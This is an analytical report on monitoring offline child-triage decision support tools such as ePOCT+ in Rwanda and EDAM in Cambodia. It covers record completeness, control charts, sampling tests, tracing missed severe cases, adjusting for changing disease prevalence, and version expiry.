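The Rwandan trial shows how much work it takes to collect good data with an offline tool. Registration assistants, hired jointly by the researchers and the health centres, entered each child's details on the tablet. They also sent a daily summary of how many children had come and any problems, so the researchers could compare the number of completed records with a separate count of patients. Completion averaged about 70%. It stayed at 75% for ten months in the centres that used ePOCT+ from the start and was 64% in the others after they switched to it.

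A dashboard showed how often each centre prescribed antibiotics, how it managed malaria, and whether staff weighed and measured the children. The mentors could use it to compare centres and discuss the trends with staff, though it did not rank outcomes.

Such a dashboard can mislead because it includes only what staff recorded. In the centres that started first, staff completed 8,509 of 11,338 records in the first five months and prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of those. The true figure could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other children received antibiotics, to 43%, if all of them did. A dashboard should show this range next to the main figure, especially for referrals.

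An independent source can help check the records. Swiss TPH's *Digital decision support tool reduces antibiotic prescription by more than 60%* reports that Rwanda's public health insurer also saw the fall in antibiotic use in its own data. Staff could not have produced the fall in the insurer's data simply by entering answers to suit the app, though that data does not confirm the fall's exact size.

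The trial's five callers obtained outcomes for 33,238 of the 47,822 new consultations. Loss to follow-up was 30% overall, with 26% in the group where more families had a phone at home and 34% in the other. Community health workers tried to reach about two-thirds of the lost families, but the researchers discarded the workers' reports because they contained implausibly few treatment failures.

The workload may explain why the team left the phone call out of routine use. Over 17 months, the five callers completed about 2,000 calls a month, or 400 each. A programme with 100 clinics, each seeing 236 young children a month, would need about 40 callers to do the same.

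A smaller team can still be useful if it chooses whom to call. Three callers could complete about 1,200 calls a month, of which 700 could go to a random sample of children. About 13% to 15% of children in the trial had not recovered or had an unplanned admission, and 700 calls would measure a share of that size to within about 2.5 percentage points. But that sample would contain only one severe complication, so the other 500 calls should go to children at higher risk, such as those whose family refused referral or whose nurse overruled the tool.

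### Why one clinic cannot see harm

Severe complications are too rare for a single clinic to notice a change in their rate. The median Rwandan centre in the group that started first saw 236 children under five each month. In TIMCI's usual-care facilities, 0.14% of the older children had a severe complication (death, or a late or unreferred admission). The table combines these figures on the assumption that complications occur independently and that the programme learns about all of them.

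| | One clinic | 100 clinics together |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five each month | 236 | 23,600 |
| Severe complications expected | About 4 a year | About 33 a month |
| Number that would raise an alarm | 9 in a year | 51 in a month |
| Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles | About 40%, after a year | About 97%, after a month |

A nurse whose clinic had eight complications in a year instead of four would probably attribute the increase to bad luck, and she might be right. The same doubling across 100 clinics, from 33 complications to 66 in one month, is almost certainly not due to chance.

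The weak point is the assumption that the programme hears about every case. In TIMCI, researchers phoned or visited the families. If a routine programme learns of only one complication in five, it will expect about seven a month, and a doubling will raise an alarm in only about one month in three. Reporting can also improve, for example because a hospital appoints a better records clerk, and reported harm would then rise even though actual harm had not.

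Pooling can also hide a local fault. Suppose the tool fails on a cheaper phone used in five of the 100 clinics, and the complication rate there doubles. This adds fewer than two cases to the monthly total of 33, which varies by about six from month to month by chance. The national team should therefore also produce totals for each version, device type, language and district. Changes take longer to detect in these smaller groups, so it is best to choose a few in advance instead of searching through dozens until one looks alarming.

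### Tracing patients back from the hospital

The programme can find individual children the tool missed much faster than it can detect a change in how many it misses. Many reviewers start by reading a random sample of records, which is the least productive way to find these children. If 1% of children are severely ill and the tool misses 10% of them, one record in 1,000 belongs to a missed child, and 60 random records have a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of including at least one. Even then, the reviewer couldn't tell that record from any other home-care case without knowing what happened to the child.

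Reviewers can find missed cases far more easily by starting with children who turned out to be severely ill than by reading random records. If the tool misses 10% of such children, a reviewer who traces 30 of them back to their triage has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one miss. A reviewer would have to read more than 3,000 random records, and know the outcome of each, to have the same chance.

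A trace could follow these steps:

1. A nurse at the district hospital lists the children who needed oxygen or organ support or who died, including those who were dead on arrival.
2. The nurse asks each family whether a clinic or community health worker saw the child in the previous week, and looks for the stamped number in the health book.
3. The district supervisor finds the tablet's record, or notes that none exists.
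4. Two clinicians read the findings without the tool's advice and judge whether the child needed referral at that visit.
5. They then decide what went wrong. The nurse may not have checked a sign, the advice may have been wrong, the nurse may have overruled it, the family may have stayed at home, or the child may have become ill only later.

The last step matters because only wrong advice is the tool's error. If most of the missed children had a danger sign that nobody asked about, a better model would not have helped them.

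One clinic sees only two or three severely ill children a month, so it would need a year to reach 30. A hundred clinics see about 236 a month, so tracing 30 a month is feasible even if only a quarter reach a hospital. Insurance data might make tracing cheaper. More than 90% of Rwandans have public health insurance, so the insurer could search its data for children admitted to hospital within a week of a clinic visit. Nobody appears to have tried this for a triage tool.

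### Whom the trace overlooks

The 96% holds only if missed children reach the hospital as often as the others. They may not, because their families were told that the illness was mild. The opposite can also happen where few families complete a referral, since a missed child who gets visibly worse may be more likely to travel than a referred child who still looks fairly well. In this example, the tool refers 900 of 1,000 severely ill children and misses 100:

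| Share of referred children who reach hospital | Share of missed children who reach hospital | Missed children among the hospital's patients | Chance that 30 traces find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60 of 600 (10%) | 96% |
| 60% | 20% | 20 of 560 (4%) | 66% |
| 20% | 40% | 40 of 220 (18%) | More than 99% |

The apparent miss rate ranges from 4% to 18% across the rows, even though the tool is the same. Tracing therefore helps find misses and learn from them, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. Measuring that requires a silent run or another study that follows up on children after they go home.

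Children who never reach one of the programme's hospitals do not appear in the trace. Newborns may be especially likely to be missed. In the Tanzanian facilities that had both the oximeter and the algorithm, Beynon and colleagues recorded low oxygen in 12 infants under two months. Staff referred eight of them, and caregivers reported that none of the eight went to a hospital. None of the 12 would have appeared in a trace that started at the hospital.

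Poor matching removes more children from the review. In Malawi, Desmond and colleagues dropped records with invalid numbers or duplicate numbers they could not resolve. A family rushing a very sick child to the clinic may well leave the health book at home, so the unmatched children are unlikely to be typical. The reviewer should search for them by name, age and village, and report how many remain unmatched.

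To find deaths at home, the programme can ask village leaders and community health workers to report every death of a child under five. A supervisor would then check whether the child had recently visited a clinic. A death is harder to overlook than a fever that has not gone away, so these reports may be better than the Rwandan ones on treatment failure. At least two people in each village should report deaths, so that the programme never relies only on the worker who treated the child.

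Supervisors can also learn from unplanned return visits. In the Rwandan trial, about 4% of children seen with the tool came back within a week without an appointment. At that rate, a clinic with 236 young children a month would see nine or ten return, few enough for the supervisor to read every record and compare the findings at the two visits.

### Control charts

A control chart helps the national team distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Each month, the team plots the same figure on a chart with a centre line at its usual level and upper and lower limits, normally three standard deviations from the centre. For a share *p* measured in *n* children, the limits are *p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If nothing has changed, only about three points in 1,000 fall outside them.

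The Rwandan referral figures make a useful test case. In the 16 centres that started first, staff recommended referral in 557 of 8,509 completed records during the first five months, or 6.55%. With 1,500 completed records a month, the chart would have these values:

- centre line: 98 referrals
- standard deviation: √(1,500 × 0.0655 × 0.9345), or about 9.6
- alarm: fewer than 70 or more than 126 referrals.

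During the next five months, the same centres referred 379 of 7,361 children, or 5.15%. This corresponds to about 77 referrals a month, which is within the limits. Each month would have had only an 18% chance of raising an alarm, although the fall over all five months is far too large to be due to chance.

A second rule catches such slow changes. The team also investigates when eight months in a row fall on the same side of the centre line, which has about a 1 in 128 probability of happening by chance in any given eight months. The team can also plot quarterly totals. For a quarter with 4,500 records, the centre line is 295 referrals and the lower limit is 245. The new rate would produce about 232, so the chart would probably raise an alarm after the first quarter.

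The method does not work for a single centre. With 94 completed records a month, six referrals are expected and the lower limit falls below zero, so the chart could never signal a drop. A month without any referrals should still prompt a phone call, because at this rate it would happen by chance only about once in 600 months.

The formula assumes that children fall ill independently of one another. Infections come in waves, so the real figures will vary more than it predicts, and the team should widen the limits if data from earlier months confirm this. With five charts for each of 100 clinics, the team should also expect about one false alarm a month from chance alone.

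A control chart can show that referrals have changed, but not whether the change is good for patients. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* reports that in Rwanda's Rwamagana district, the share of people whom community health workers referred fell from 79.8% to 32.5% when the workers began using a digital screening tool. The researchers consider this an improvement because the workers treated more people in the village. A control chart would have raised an alarm in the first month, but it would have looked the same if the tool had missed half the sick patients.

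The team can narrow down the cause of a drop in referrals by charting each earlier step separately. If the tool recommends as many referrals as before but fewer children go, staff are overruling it more often or families are refusing. If staff record fewer danger signs, fewer sick children may be coming, perhaps because the malaria season has ended. Staff may also have stopped checking for the signs, or learned which answers lead to a referral and begun avoiding them. ePOCT+ highlights the answers that lead to a severe diagnosis and a referral. Tan and colleagues added the highlighting because clinicians had chosen such answers and then disagreed with the result. It prevents mistakes, but it also shows nurses who want to avoid a referral which answers not to choose.

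### Acceptance tests on a small sample

Charts need months of data, whereas an acceptance test assesses a clinic in a single visit. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* explains that the method comes from industry, where an inspector takes a random sample from a batch of goods and rejects the batch if the number of defects reaches a fixed limit. Public health programmes adopted it in the 1980s to find areas with poor coverage.

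*Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* applies lot quality assurance sampling to clinic records. The health ministry wanted to know whether HIV clinics' treatment cards matched their registers. It regarded 95% agreement or more as good and 85% or less as poor, and it accepted a 10% risk of failing a good clinic and a 5% risk of passing a poor one. The smallest sample that meets these conditions is 76 cards. A clinic fails if seven or more of them disagree with the register, and only clinics that fail need a full review.

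A supervisor could use the same numbers for a triage tool. She would pick 76 children at random from the clinic's paper register and check whether the tablet's record shows the same referral decision. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a clinic fails:

| True share of records that disagree | Chance that the clinic fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 95% |
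| 20% | More than 99% |

The test separates good clinics from poor ones well but is not much use for clinics in between. A clinic with 10% disagreement could easily pass on one visit and fail on the next without having changed.

At the 70% uptake seen in Rwanda, about 23 of the 76 children would have no complete record on the tablet, and almost every clinic would fail for that reason alone, so the supervisor should first report the share of children with a record and then draw the 76 from those who have both.

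She should also spread the sample over several weeks and all the staff, because records from the same nurse or week tend to be alike. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* presents a way to calculate the larger sample that such clustering requires.

Passing this test means only that the two records agree. If the nurse guessed the breathing rate and copied it into the register, both records will contain the same guess. The test also provides no information about missed emergencies, since 76 ordinary patients will on average include fewer than one severely ill child.

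### When a clinic goes quiet

A clinic may send no records because its router is broken, a battery is flat, or its staff have stopped using the tool. It may also be treating children as usual with a faulty tablet that cannot send anything. The programme cannot tell these cases apart from a distance, so it should treat the first missed deadline as a warning.

The Rwandan trial recorded its gaps unusually well. It enrolled no one on 451 of its 6,556 clinic days.

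| Reason | Clinic days |
|---|---|
| No health worker trained to use the app was present | 204 |
| The registration assistant was off duty | 180 |
| Power or IT problem | 53 |
| Other | 14 |

Technical faults caused only about one in eight lost days, even though the tool ran on tablets in rural clinics. The trial supplied IT support, so a routine programme would probably lose more days to faults. Still, anyone calling a clinic that is not reporting should first ask who is on duty. Staff turnover was highest in the remote parts of the district where the tool's uptake was also lower.

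Leaving out clinics that don't report can make the programme look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 clinics report and refer 85% of their severely ill children, while the other 20 refer 50%. The true average is 78%, but the national report will show 85%. The report should therefore state how many clinics each figure covers.

The deadline has to suit the clinic. A clinic with a daily connection might be overdue after a week, while one without a signal might be overdue if its text message does not arrive or its supervisor does not visit on time. Once a clinic is overdue, someone should phone on the next working day and, if nobody answers, visit within two weeks.

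Gaps in the records can also be found after they arrive. A clinic with 236 young children a month sees about 11 on each working day, so a working day with no records is almost never due to chance. Numbers missing from the record sequence reveal deleted or lost records.

A clinic can also send every record on time and still leave out danger signs. Even at the 7% rate that caregivers in Kenya and Senegal reported after the tool arrived, a clinic of this size would record about 16 children with a danger sign in a month. If it records none, the supervisor should visit as soon as if the tablet had stopped sending records, and sit in on a morning of consultations.

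## Detecting and handling changes in disease mix

A triage tool's advice can get worse when the mix of diseases among a clinic's patients changes, even if the clinic sends complete and honest records every week. In the rainy season, a feverish two-year-old in many districts probably has malaria. In the dry season, a child with the same temperature and the same answers on the tablet more likely has a cold. The developers set the tool's rules or weights for patients from particular places and months, and the software keeps applying them when those patients are no longer typical.

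An illness can become more or less common but look the same as before, as malaria does with the rains. It can stay as common but look different, for instance if more families give paracetamol before coming to the clinic and the fever has gone by the time the nurse takes the patient's temperature. Or a new illness can arrive, as covid-19 did in 2020. Arithmetic alone can correct the tool only when an illness becomes more or less common, because the tool still catches the same share of the patients who have it. If the illness looks different or is new, that share is unknown until somebody examines and tests patients.

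### How prevalence changes what the advice means

Suppose clinics that have run out of rapid tests use a tool that flags feverish children as likely to have malaria. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The table shows the tool's results for 1,000 feverish children as the share who have malaria (the prevalence) changes.

| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
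| Flagged, with malaria | 45 | 270 | 540 |
| Flagged, without malaria | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| Cleared, with malaria | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared, without malaria | 855 | 630 | 360 |
| Chance that a flagged child is ill | 32% | 79% | 93% |
| Chance that a cleared child is ill | 0.6% | 4.5% | 14% |

When prevalence falls from 30% to 5%, two out of three flagged children would get malaria drugs they do not need, and might get no treatment for the illness they do have. When it rises to 60%, the main risk is to the cleared children, one in seven of whom would go home with untreated malaria. The software is the same in all three columns, so no check of the app would find a fault.

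Moving a tool to a new place has the same effect as a change of season. Tan (2024), in *Digital Clinical Support Tools to Improve Child Health*, warns developers to be careful with warning signs that researchers identified in hospitals, partly because severe disease is rarer in primary care. When an illness is rarer, a test must be stronger for its positive results to be right as often. The strength of a positive result is its likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this tool. For a flag to be right 79% of the time at 5% prevalence, the ratio would have to be about 73, which would require a specificity of 98.8% at the same sensitivity. Tan and colleagues used this reasoning in ePOCT+. Few children without severe illness need antibiotics, so they added a C-reactive protein test to several branches to make an antibiotic recommendation harder to trigger.

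### Correcting the score and estimating prevalence

If a tool produces a probability, the programme can correct it without retraining the model. The correction uses odds, the probability that a child is ill divided by the probability that the child is not. If *p*₀ is the prevalence in the data behind the tool and *p*₁ is the prevalence now, then

new odds = old odds × [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

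A child whom the tool scores at 50% when prevalence is 30% has odds of disease of 1. If prevalence falls to 5%, the corrected odds are 0.12 and the probability is 11%. If prevalence rises to 60%, the probability is 78%. A child with a 6% risk of needing hospital care would be referred at a threshold of 5%. If severe illness falls from 1% to 0.5% of children, that child's corrected risk is 3.1%, which is below the threshold, and the child would go home.

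The correction changes the point at which the tool recommends referral but not the order in which it ranks children, so it cannot fix a tool that ranks them badly. It also needs a probability that was accurate to begin with, which neither a rule-based algorithm nor an on-device language model produces. For a language model, developers could instead add a line such as "malaria is now common here" to its instructions and test the result as a new version.

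The programme also needs to know the current prevalence, and it can estimate this from the share of children the tool flags. That share contains the ill children the tool catches plus the healthy ones it flags by mistake. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and flags 14% of children, the estimated prevalence is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. One clinic has too few patients for a precise estimate. With 236 children a month, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 10%, whereas with 23,600 children in 100 clinics it runs from about 4.4% to 5.6%. When the illness is rare, the estimate also depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity is 88% instead of 90%, the estimate falls to 2.6%.

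### When sensitivity has moved

Both formulas assume that the tool still catches 90% of children with malaria. Suppose prevalence stays at 30%, but sensitivity falls to 50% because more children arrive after a dose of shop-bought medicine. The tool now flags 22% of children instead of 34%, and the prevalence formula gives 15%. The team would conclude that malaria had halved and that only 2% of the cleared children have it, when 19% do. If the team then applied the odds correction, it would lower every child's score and miss even more children with malaria.

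The share of children flagged can't show whether malaria has become less common or the tool is missing more cases, because it depends on both. A district team can tell the difference by testing 30 children whom the tool has cleared for malaria. If the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 50%, the team has a 95% chance of finding at least three with malaria. If malaria has halved instead, the chance is 2%. Testing only flagged children would not reveal the cases the tool misses. Rapid tests can also miss cases, because some malaria parasites, notably in the Horn of Africa, no longer make the protein that most of these tests detect. The team should therefore check some of the negative results with a microscope.

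The best-known failure of this type involved a connected statistical model that warned staff of sepsis in American hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Some of the rise was probably correct, since patients with planned operations stayed at home and those who remained were sicker, but the alert count could not show how much. The Michigan hospital noticed the problem quickly because nurses on the same wards were getting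 the alerts. In a hundred scattered clinics, each nurse would see only a few more flags than usual and might not notice the change.

Researchers have since built monitors that look for such changes without waiting for outcomes. The monitors compare patients' recent measurements with those from a reference period and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted deaths among inpatients. Retraining the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved its predictions during the pandemic. The hospitals had laboratory results for many patients and eventually learned who had died, and the retraining required those outcomes. A programme with offline tablets could run the comparison on its synchronised records,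 but it would rarely have the outcomes needed for retraining.

### What a clinic can count without a diagnosis

Simpler counts can do much of the same work. Severe complications are too rare for one clinic to notice a change, but complaints are not. In the Rwandan trial of ePOCT+, between 24% and 31% of children had stomach or bowel complaints. A clinic with 236 young children a month would see about 16 such children a week, and a week with 32 would stand out even on a paper tally. Four counts are worth keeping:

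| Count | Real change it can reveal | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children the tool rates urgent | More severe illness | A new nurse, a new version, floods that keep mild cases at home |
| Share of malaria tests that are positive | The start or end of the malaria season | Staff testing only the sickest children, faulty tests |
| Complaints by week | An outbreak of diarrhoea, cough or rash | Changed questions in the app, a neighbouring clinic closing |
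| Cases the tool could not place | A new illness, or a known one that looks different | Untrained staff, a language the tool handles badly |

The share of malaria tests that are positive depends on who gets tested, although it looks like the most objective of the four. Kulinkina and colleagues recorded positive results in 2.9% of tests in the centres giving usual care and in 1.9% after those centres switched to ePOCT+, a fall of about a third. But staff tested 65% of feverish children before the switch and 76% after it, and the extra children were probably less likely to have malaria. As a share of all feverish children, positive tests fell by about a quarter, from 1.9% to 1.5%. The programme should therefore report the numbers of feverish children, tests and positive results together. At these rates a clinic would find only two or three positive children a month, so the district has to pool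 results across clinics.

The complaints that staff record depend on the software as well as the patients. During the same study phase, staff recorded ear, nose, throat or mouth complaints in 28% of children in the centres with ePOCT+ and in 9% in the centres without it. The 9% figure rose to 16% after those centres switched to ePOCT+. The two groups may have had somewhat different patients, but a more likely explanation is that the algorithm prompted staff to ask about these symptoms. Programmes should therefore not compare complaint rates from before and after an app update.

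Nurses' disagreements with the tool help with cases it could not classify. ePOCT+ lets staff reject a proposed diagnosis. *Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children* analysed 27,593 consultations from 36 facilities and found that, for children over two months old, staff accepted 94% of diagnoses in Tanzania and 67% in Rwanda. Interviews showed that staff rejected diagnoses because they disagreed with them, misunderstood the terms, or did not want to refer the child. Because acceptance differed so much between countries, the overall rejection rate is a poor indicator of disease. A sudden rise in rejections of one diagnosis in one district is more informative, particularly if several nurses give the same reason.

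A tool with a narrow task records only part of any change in disease mix. In a Cambodian trial of a rule-based fever app, staff screened 49,432 patients and enrolled 4,752, about one in ten. Cholera often causes no fever, so an outbreak could fill the clinics while the app's counts stayed flat. The daily paper tally would still show the rise, because it includes every sick child who comes, whether or not the tool assesses them.

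### Telling an outbreak from an ordinary disturbance

Seasons cause the most predictable false alarms. A control chart with one centre line for the whole year will signal every time the rains start, so the programme should compare each week with the same weeks in earlier years. In the first year, when it has no earlier data from the tool, it can only compare with the clinic's paper registers or with neighbouring clinics that don't have the tool.

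Stock-outs of malaria tests are harder to spot because they can make malaria appear to rise. In a hypothetical week, 100 feverish children come to a clinic and ten have malaria. If the nurse tests them all, 10% of the tests are positive. If only 20 tests are left and the nurse uses them on the children who look sickest, six may be positive, or 30%. The shortage alone triples the positive rate, and the tablet can reveal this only if it records why a child was not tested.

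Staff changes affect almost every count. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* (Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2025) used records from 20,085 consultations in 16 Rwandan health centres to look for gaps in health workers' skills, so the same records reflect both the children's illnesses and the nurses' skills. For *Lessons from the field*, Mishra, Wynberg and colleagues (2026) watched health workers use the fever app in rural Cambodia. Inexperienced staff struggled with yes-or-no questions about vomiting and lethargy, and some of their answers led to inappropriate referrals. If an experienced nurse leaves such a clinic, the share of patients rated urgent could jump within a week. The researchers also saw flooded roads reduce attendance, and clinics send trained staff away on outreach work.

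The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A phone call does little harm, so one unusual count should be enough to prompt it. The supervisor can ask who was on duty, which tests and drugs have run out, whether the roads are open and whether the nurse has seen anything odd. Changing the tool's settings can harm children in every clinic that gets the change, so it should wait until someone has tested patients and either a second count agrees or neighbouring clinics report the same thing. If there is a cluster of severely ill children with similar symptoms, the district should investigate it the same day, even if every chart looks normal.

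### Seasonal settings, fixed rules and outbreak notices

The programme can prepare settings in advance for malaria and other illnesses that come and go predictably. IMCI's fever chart already does this in a simple form, by distinguishing high from low malaria risk. *Dynamic Clinical Algorithms* argues for also feeding the season and recent local incidence into the algorithm, so that health workers would consider malaria or dengue mainly when those diseases are likely. It suggests that people control these adjustments at first, and that automatic adjustments follow once data and confidence improve.

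The benefit of a seasonal setting can be large. Suppose the malaria tool has a cautious setting with 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity, alongside the usual 90% for both. Per 1,000 feverish children, the cautious setting would have these effects:

| | Wet season, prevalence 60% | Dry season, prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra children with malaria found | 42 | 3 or 4 |
| Extra children flagged by mistake | 60 | about 142 |

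In the wet season, the programme accepts fewer than two mistaken flags for each extra child found, but in the dry season it would accept about 40. With one setting for the whole year, the ministry has to choose between missing children in one season and overtreating others in the other season.

The tablet can store both the rainy-season and dry-season settings from the start, so switching needs no download. Neither setting should weaken the danger-sign rule. The date alone is a poor trigger because rains can come late and tablet clocks can reset. It is safer for the district to send a short code by text message or radio for the nurse to enter. The screen should show which setting is active. Districts at different altitudes may need different switching dates.

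Prepared settings do not help when an illness is new or looks different. The programme can then switch off the statistical or language model and rely on the fixed rules for danger signs, malaria testing and return visits. This fallback is crude because many severely ill children have no danger sign, so nurses should ask every feverish child to come back within two days while the model is off. The return visits will add to the clinic's work, but they help cover this weakness in the rules, and the programme does not yet know how often the model would be wrong about the new or changed illness.

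An outbreak notice is the fastest response because it doesn't depend on the software. The district could phone or radio every clinic with a message such as "Until 30 June, refer every child with fever and this rash, whatever the tablet advises, and call us about each one." The notice needs an end date so that staff don't keep following it after the outbreak. The nurse should repeat it back, write it down and fix it to the tablet's cover, where the next nurse on duty will see it. The district should keep calling clinics that have not confirmed. The notice is more important if the tablet runs a language model, which may answer questions about the new illness fluently from guidelines that predate it.

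### A fever algorithm for Cambodia after malaria declined

Disease mix can also change slowly and for good. Mishra and colleagues report that malaria cases in Cambodia fell by 76% between 2015 and 2022, so most fevers there now have other causes, which rural health workers have few means of diagnosing. In Chew, Wynberg and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm to improve primary care*, the response is a new rule-based algorithm called EDAM. It guides the health worker through these steps:

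1. The worker measures vital signs, including blood oxygen, and checks for danger signs.
2. If there is a danger sign, the app advises a malaria test, an antibiotic and immediate referral.
3. If there is none, the worker records symptoms and does a malaria test.
4. For patients with certain respiratory symptoms, the app also asks for a C-reactive protein test. Below 10 mg/L it advises against antibiotics, above 80 it recommends them, and in between it advises against them unless the worker is concerned.

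The protocol describes an app that can work without a connection, but Mishra and colleagues list offline use as a possible improvement for future versions. The trial may therefore not be evidence about offline use.

*Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* (Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) randomised 30 health centres and enrolled 4,752 patients aged one year or older. Staff prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients with the app and 60.5% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.64, but the confidence interval was 0.20 to 1.99, so the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

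Outdated assumptions weakened both the trial and the care it studied. The researchers had expected 25% of usual-care patients to receive antibiotics and had assumed an intracluster correlation of 0.025. The actual correlation was 0.43, because some centres gave antibiotics to almost everyone and one gave them to nobody. With about 158 patients per centre, the sample of 4,752 provided about as much statistical information as 69 independent patients. Staff had two days of training and no close mentoring. Their consultations with the app took a median of 29 minutes, while they said a fever consultation normally took less than five.

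The referral results matter more for triage. The app advised sending 376 of 2,324 patients (16%) to hospital, and staff agreed with 25 of these referrals. Health workers said some danger signs had poor specificity, although the signs came from international guidelines. The researchers' table lists danger signs in only 101 patients, so either other parts of the algorithm produced most of the referral advice or the two figures count different things.

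Among patients whom staff did not refer, five with the app and six without it entered hospital or died within a week. Even if the app had flagged all five in its group, and all 25 referrals were necessary, only 30 of the 376 flagged patients (8%) are known to have needed a hospital. Researchers lost track of 14% of patients, so the true share may be higher. Still, a low share is expected when severe illness is rare, and staff who see that nine out of ten warnings are unnecessary will probably ignore the necessary one too. When a programme adapts its tool to a decline in malaria, it should therefore measure how often the referral advice is right in the new disease mix, as well as replacing the malaria branches.

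### DYNAMIC's plan to keep the algorithm up to date

The most ambitious attempt to track disease continuously was DYNAMIC, a project by the team behind ePOCT+ that Unisanté in Lausanne began leading in 2019. Tan and colleagues criticised earlier algorithms as static and unable to adapt to changing epidemiology. DYNAMIC aimed for the last layer of WHO's scheme for turning guidelines into software, in which developers train and optimise algorithms on local data. Swiss TPH's *The Dynamic Project* (2024) describes the intended cycle, in which a program called medAL-outbreak would help staff spot epidemiological patterns as they happened, and researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, would use machine learning on anonymised records to propose improvements.

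ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Dynamic CDSA to Manage Sick Children in Rwanda (DYNAMIC-RW)* describes a plan to keep the algorithm's medical content essentially fixed in the first phase and allow changes in the second. Clinical experts would judge whether each proposed change was coherent, safe and useful, and researchers would run it on past consultations. If the change looked beneficial and enough future cases were likely, they would randomise individual patients to the old or new version. Clinics would adopt the change only if that test confirmed the benefit.

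Little of this has appeared in the published results. Swiss TPH's project page *DYNAMIC*, with figures from January 2022, still listed medAL-outbreak and the machine-learning features as next steps. Ifakara Health Institute, a Tanzanian partner, gives March 2023 as the project's end date. Kulinkina and colleagues report no update based on surveillance data in their account of the Rwandan trial. The documented changes came from nurses and experts. The team studied why staff rejected diagnoses and adapted the algorithms, and acceptance of some diagnoses improved afterward.

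Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, trained a model on about 130,000 ePOCT+ visits from 92 facilities without pooling the clinics' data. When they hid 70% of the measurements, its accuracy score was 22% higher than that of a conventional shared model, compared with 4% higher when nothing was hidden. This could help during stock-outs, when test results go missing. But the main outside test used 18 facilities left out of training, which is different from testing the model on a later season or a new illness. They call the study a proof of concept and did not design it to change ePOCT+.

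DYNAMIC's procedure suits slow changes better than outbreaks, because a season could end before the randomised test had enough patients. In the Rwandan trial's completed records, only 291 feverish children tested positive for malaria. Randomising all of them to test a new malaria rule would have put about 145 in each group, enough to detect a doubling of treatment failure from 13% to 26% but not a modest improvement.

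## Updating, suspending and withdrawing the tool

Developers can switch off a cloud tool everywhere within minutes if it gives dangerous advice, but an offline tablet will keep giving that advice until someone reaches it or the software stops by itself.

*From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an error in version 1 of a browser-based research prototype that Ahmed built to calculate children's intravenous fluids. For a 20 kg child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, who has already received 400 ml for shock, the prototype advises another 600 ml where a British guideline implies 1,000 ml. Ahmed plans a corrected version 2, but copies of version 1 saved for offline use may never be updated.

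Even networked devices can keep running old versions. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* reports that Parkview Health, an American hospital system, typically updates 75% of its infusion pumps within 72 hours. Staff then have to search storage units, ambulances and off-site locations for the pumps that are hardest to find.

### Expiry dates

When nobody can contact the clinic, only a built-in expiry date can withdraw a version of the tool. The app compares the tablet's date with the expiry date, warns the nurse for some weeks and then stops giving advice. Because tablet clocks can reset, the app should also record the latest date the clock has shown and count consultations, so that the version expires after a set number. In a clinic that sees 236 young children a month, a limit of 750 consultations would end a version after about three months, whatever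 the clock shows.

The right interval depends on how often supervisors visit. In this example, supervisors renew or replace the version at each visit, and one planned visit in ten fails.

| Planned visits | Version expires after | Most children a clinic could see with a withdrawn version | Clinics out of 100 without a valid version after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 month | 240 | 10 |
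| Monthly | 2 months | 470 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 710 | 10 |
| Quarterly | 6 months | 1,420 | 1 |

An expiry period of two visit intervals is a reasonable compromise, but floods and strikes can block several visits in a row and make lapses more common than the table shows. Visiting 100 clinics monthly takes 1,200 journeys a year, compared with 400 for quarterly visits.

A phone call could replace some journeys. The nurse would read out a code from the screen, and the district would reply with a renewal code that works only for that tablet and version. Once the programme withdrew a version, the district would stop issuing codes for it. The district would need someone to answer the phone, and nurses without a signal would have to travel to find one.

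### When nobody can renew the version

Remote clinics are the most likely to let the tool expire, and they have the least other help. In the earlier illustration, staff referred 50 of 100 severely ill children without a tool and 85 with it. At those rates, a clinic that lost a sound tool would refer about one fewer severely ill child each month. An old version is also as accurate as when evaluators tested it, unless diseases or guidelines have changed. These are good reasons against an expiry date that switches the whole tool off, but without any expiry date a remote clinic could use a withdrawn version for years.

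Ahmed suggests a milder measure, which is to show an expiry banner after a set interval and the version and date on every output. A banner alone is probably too weak, since staff who enter answers to questions they never asked will also dismiss a warning. A better default is for the model to stop working at expiry while the fixed danger-sign rules stay active, because they come from IMCI, which changes slowly.

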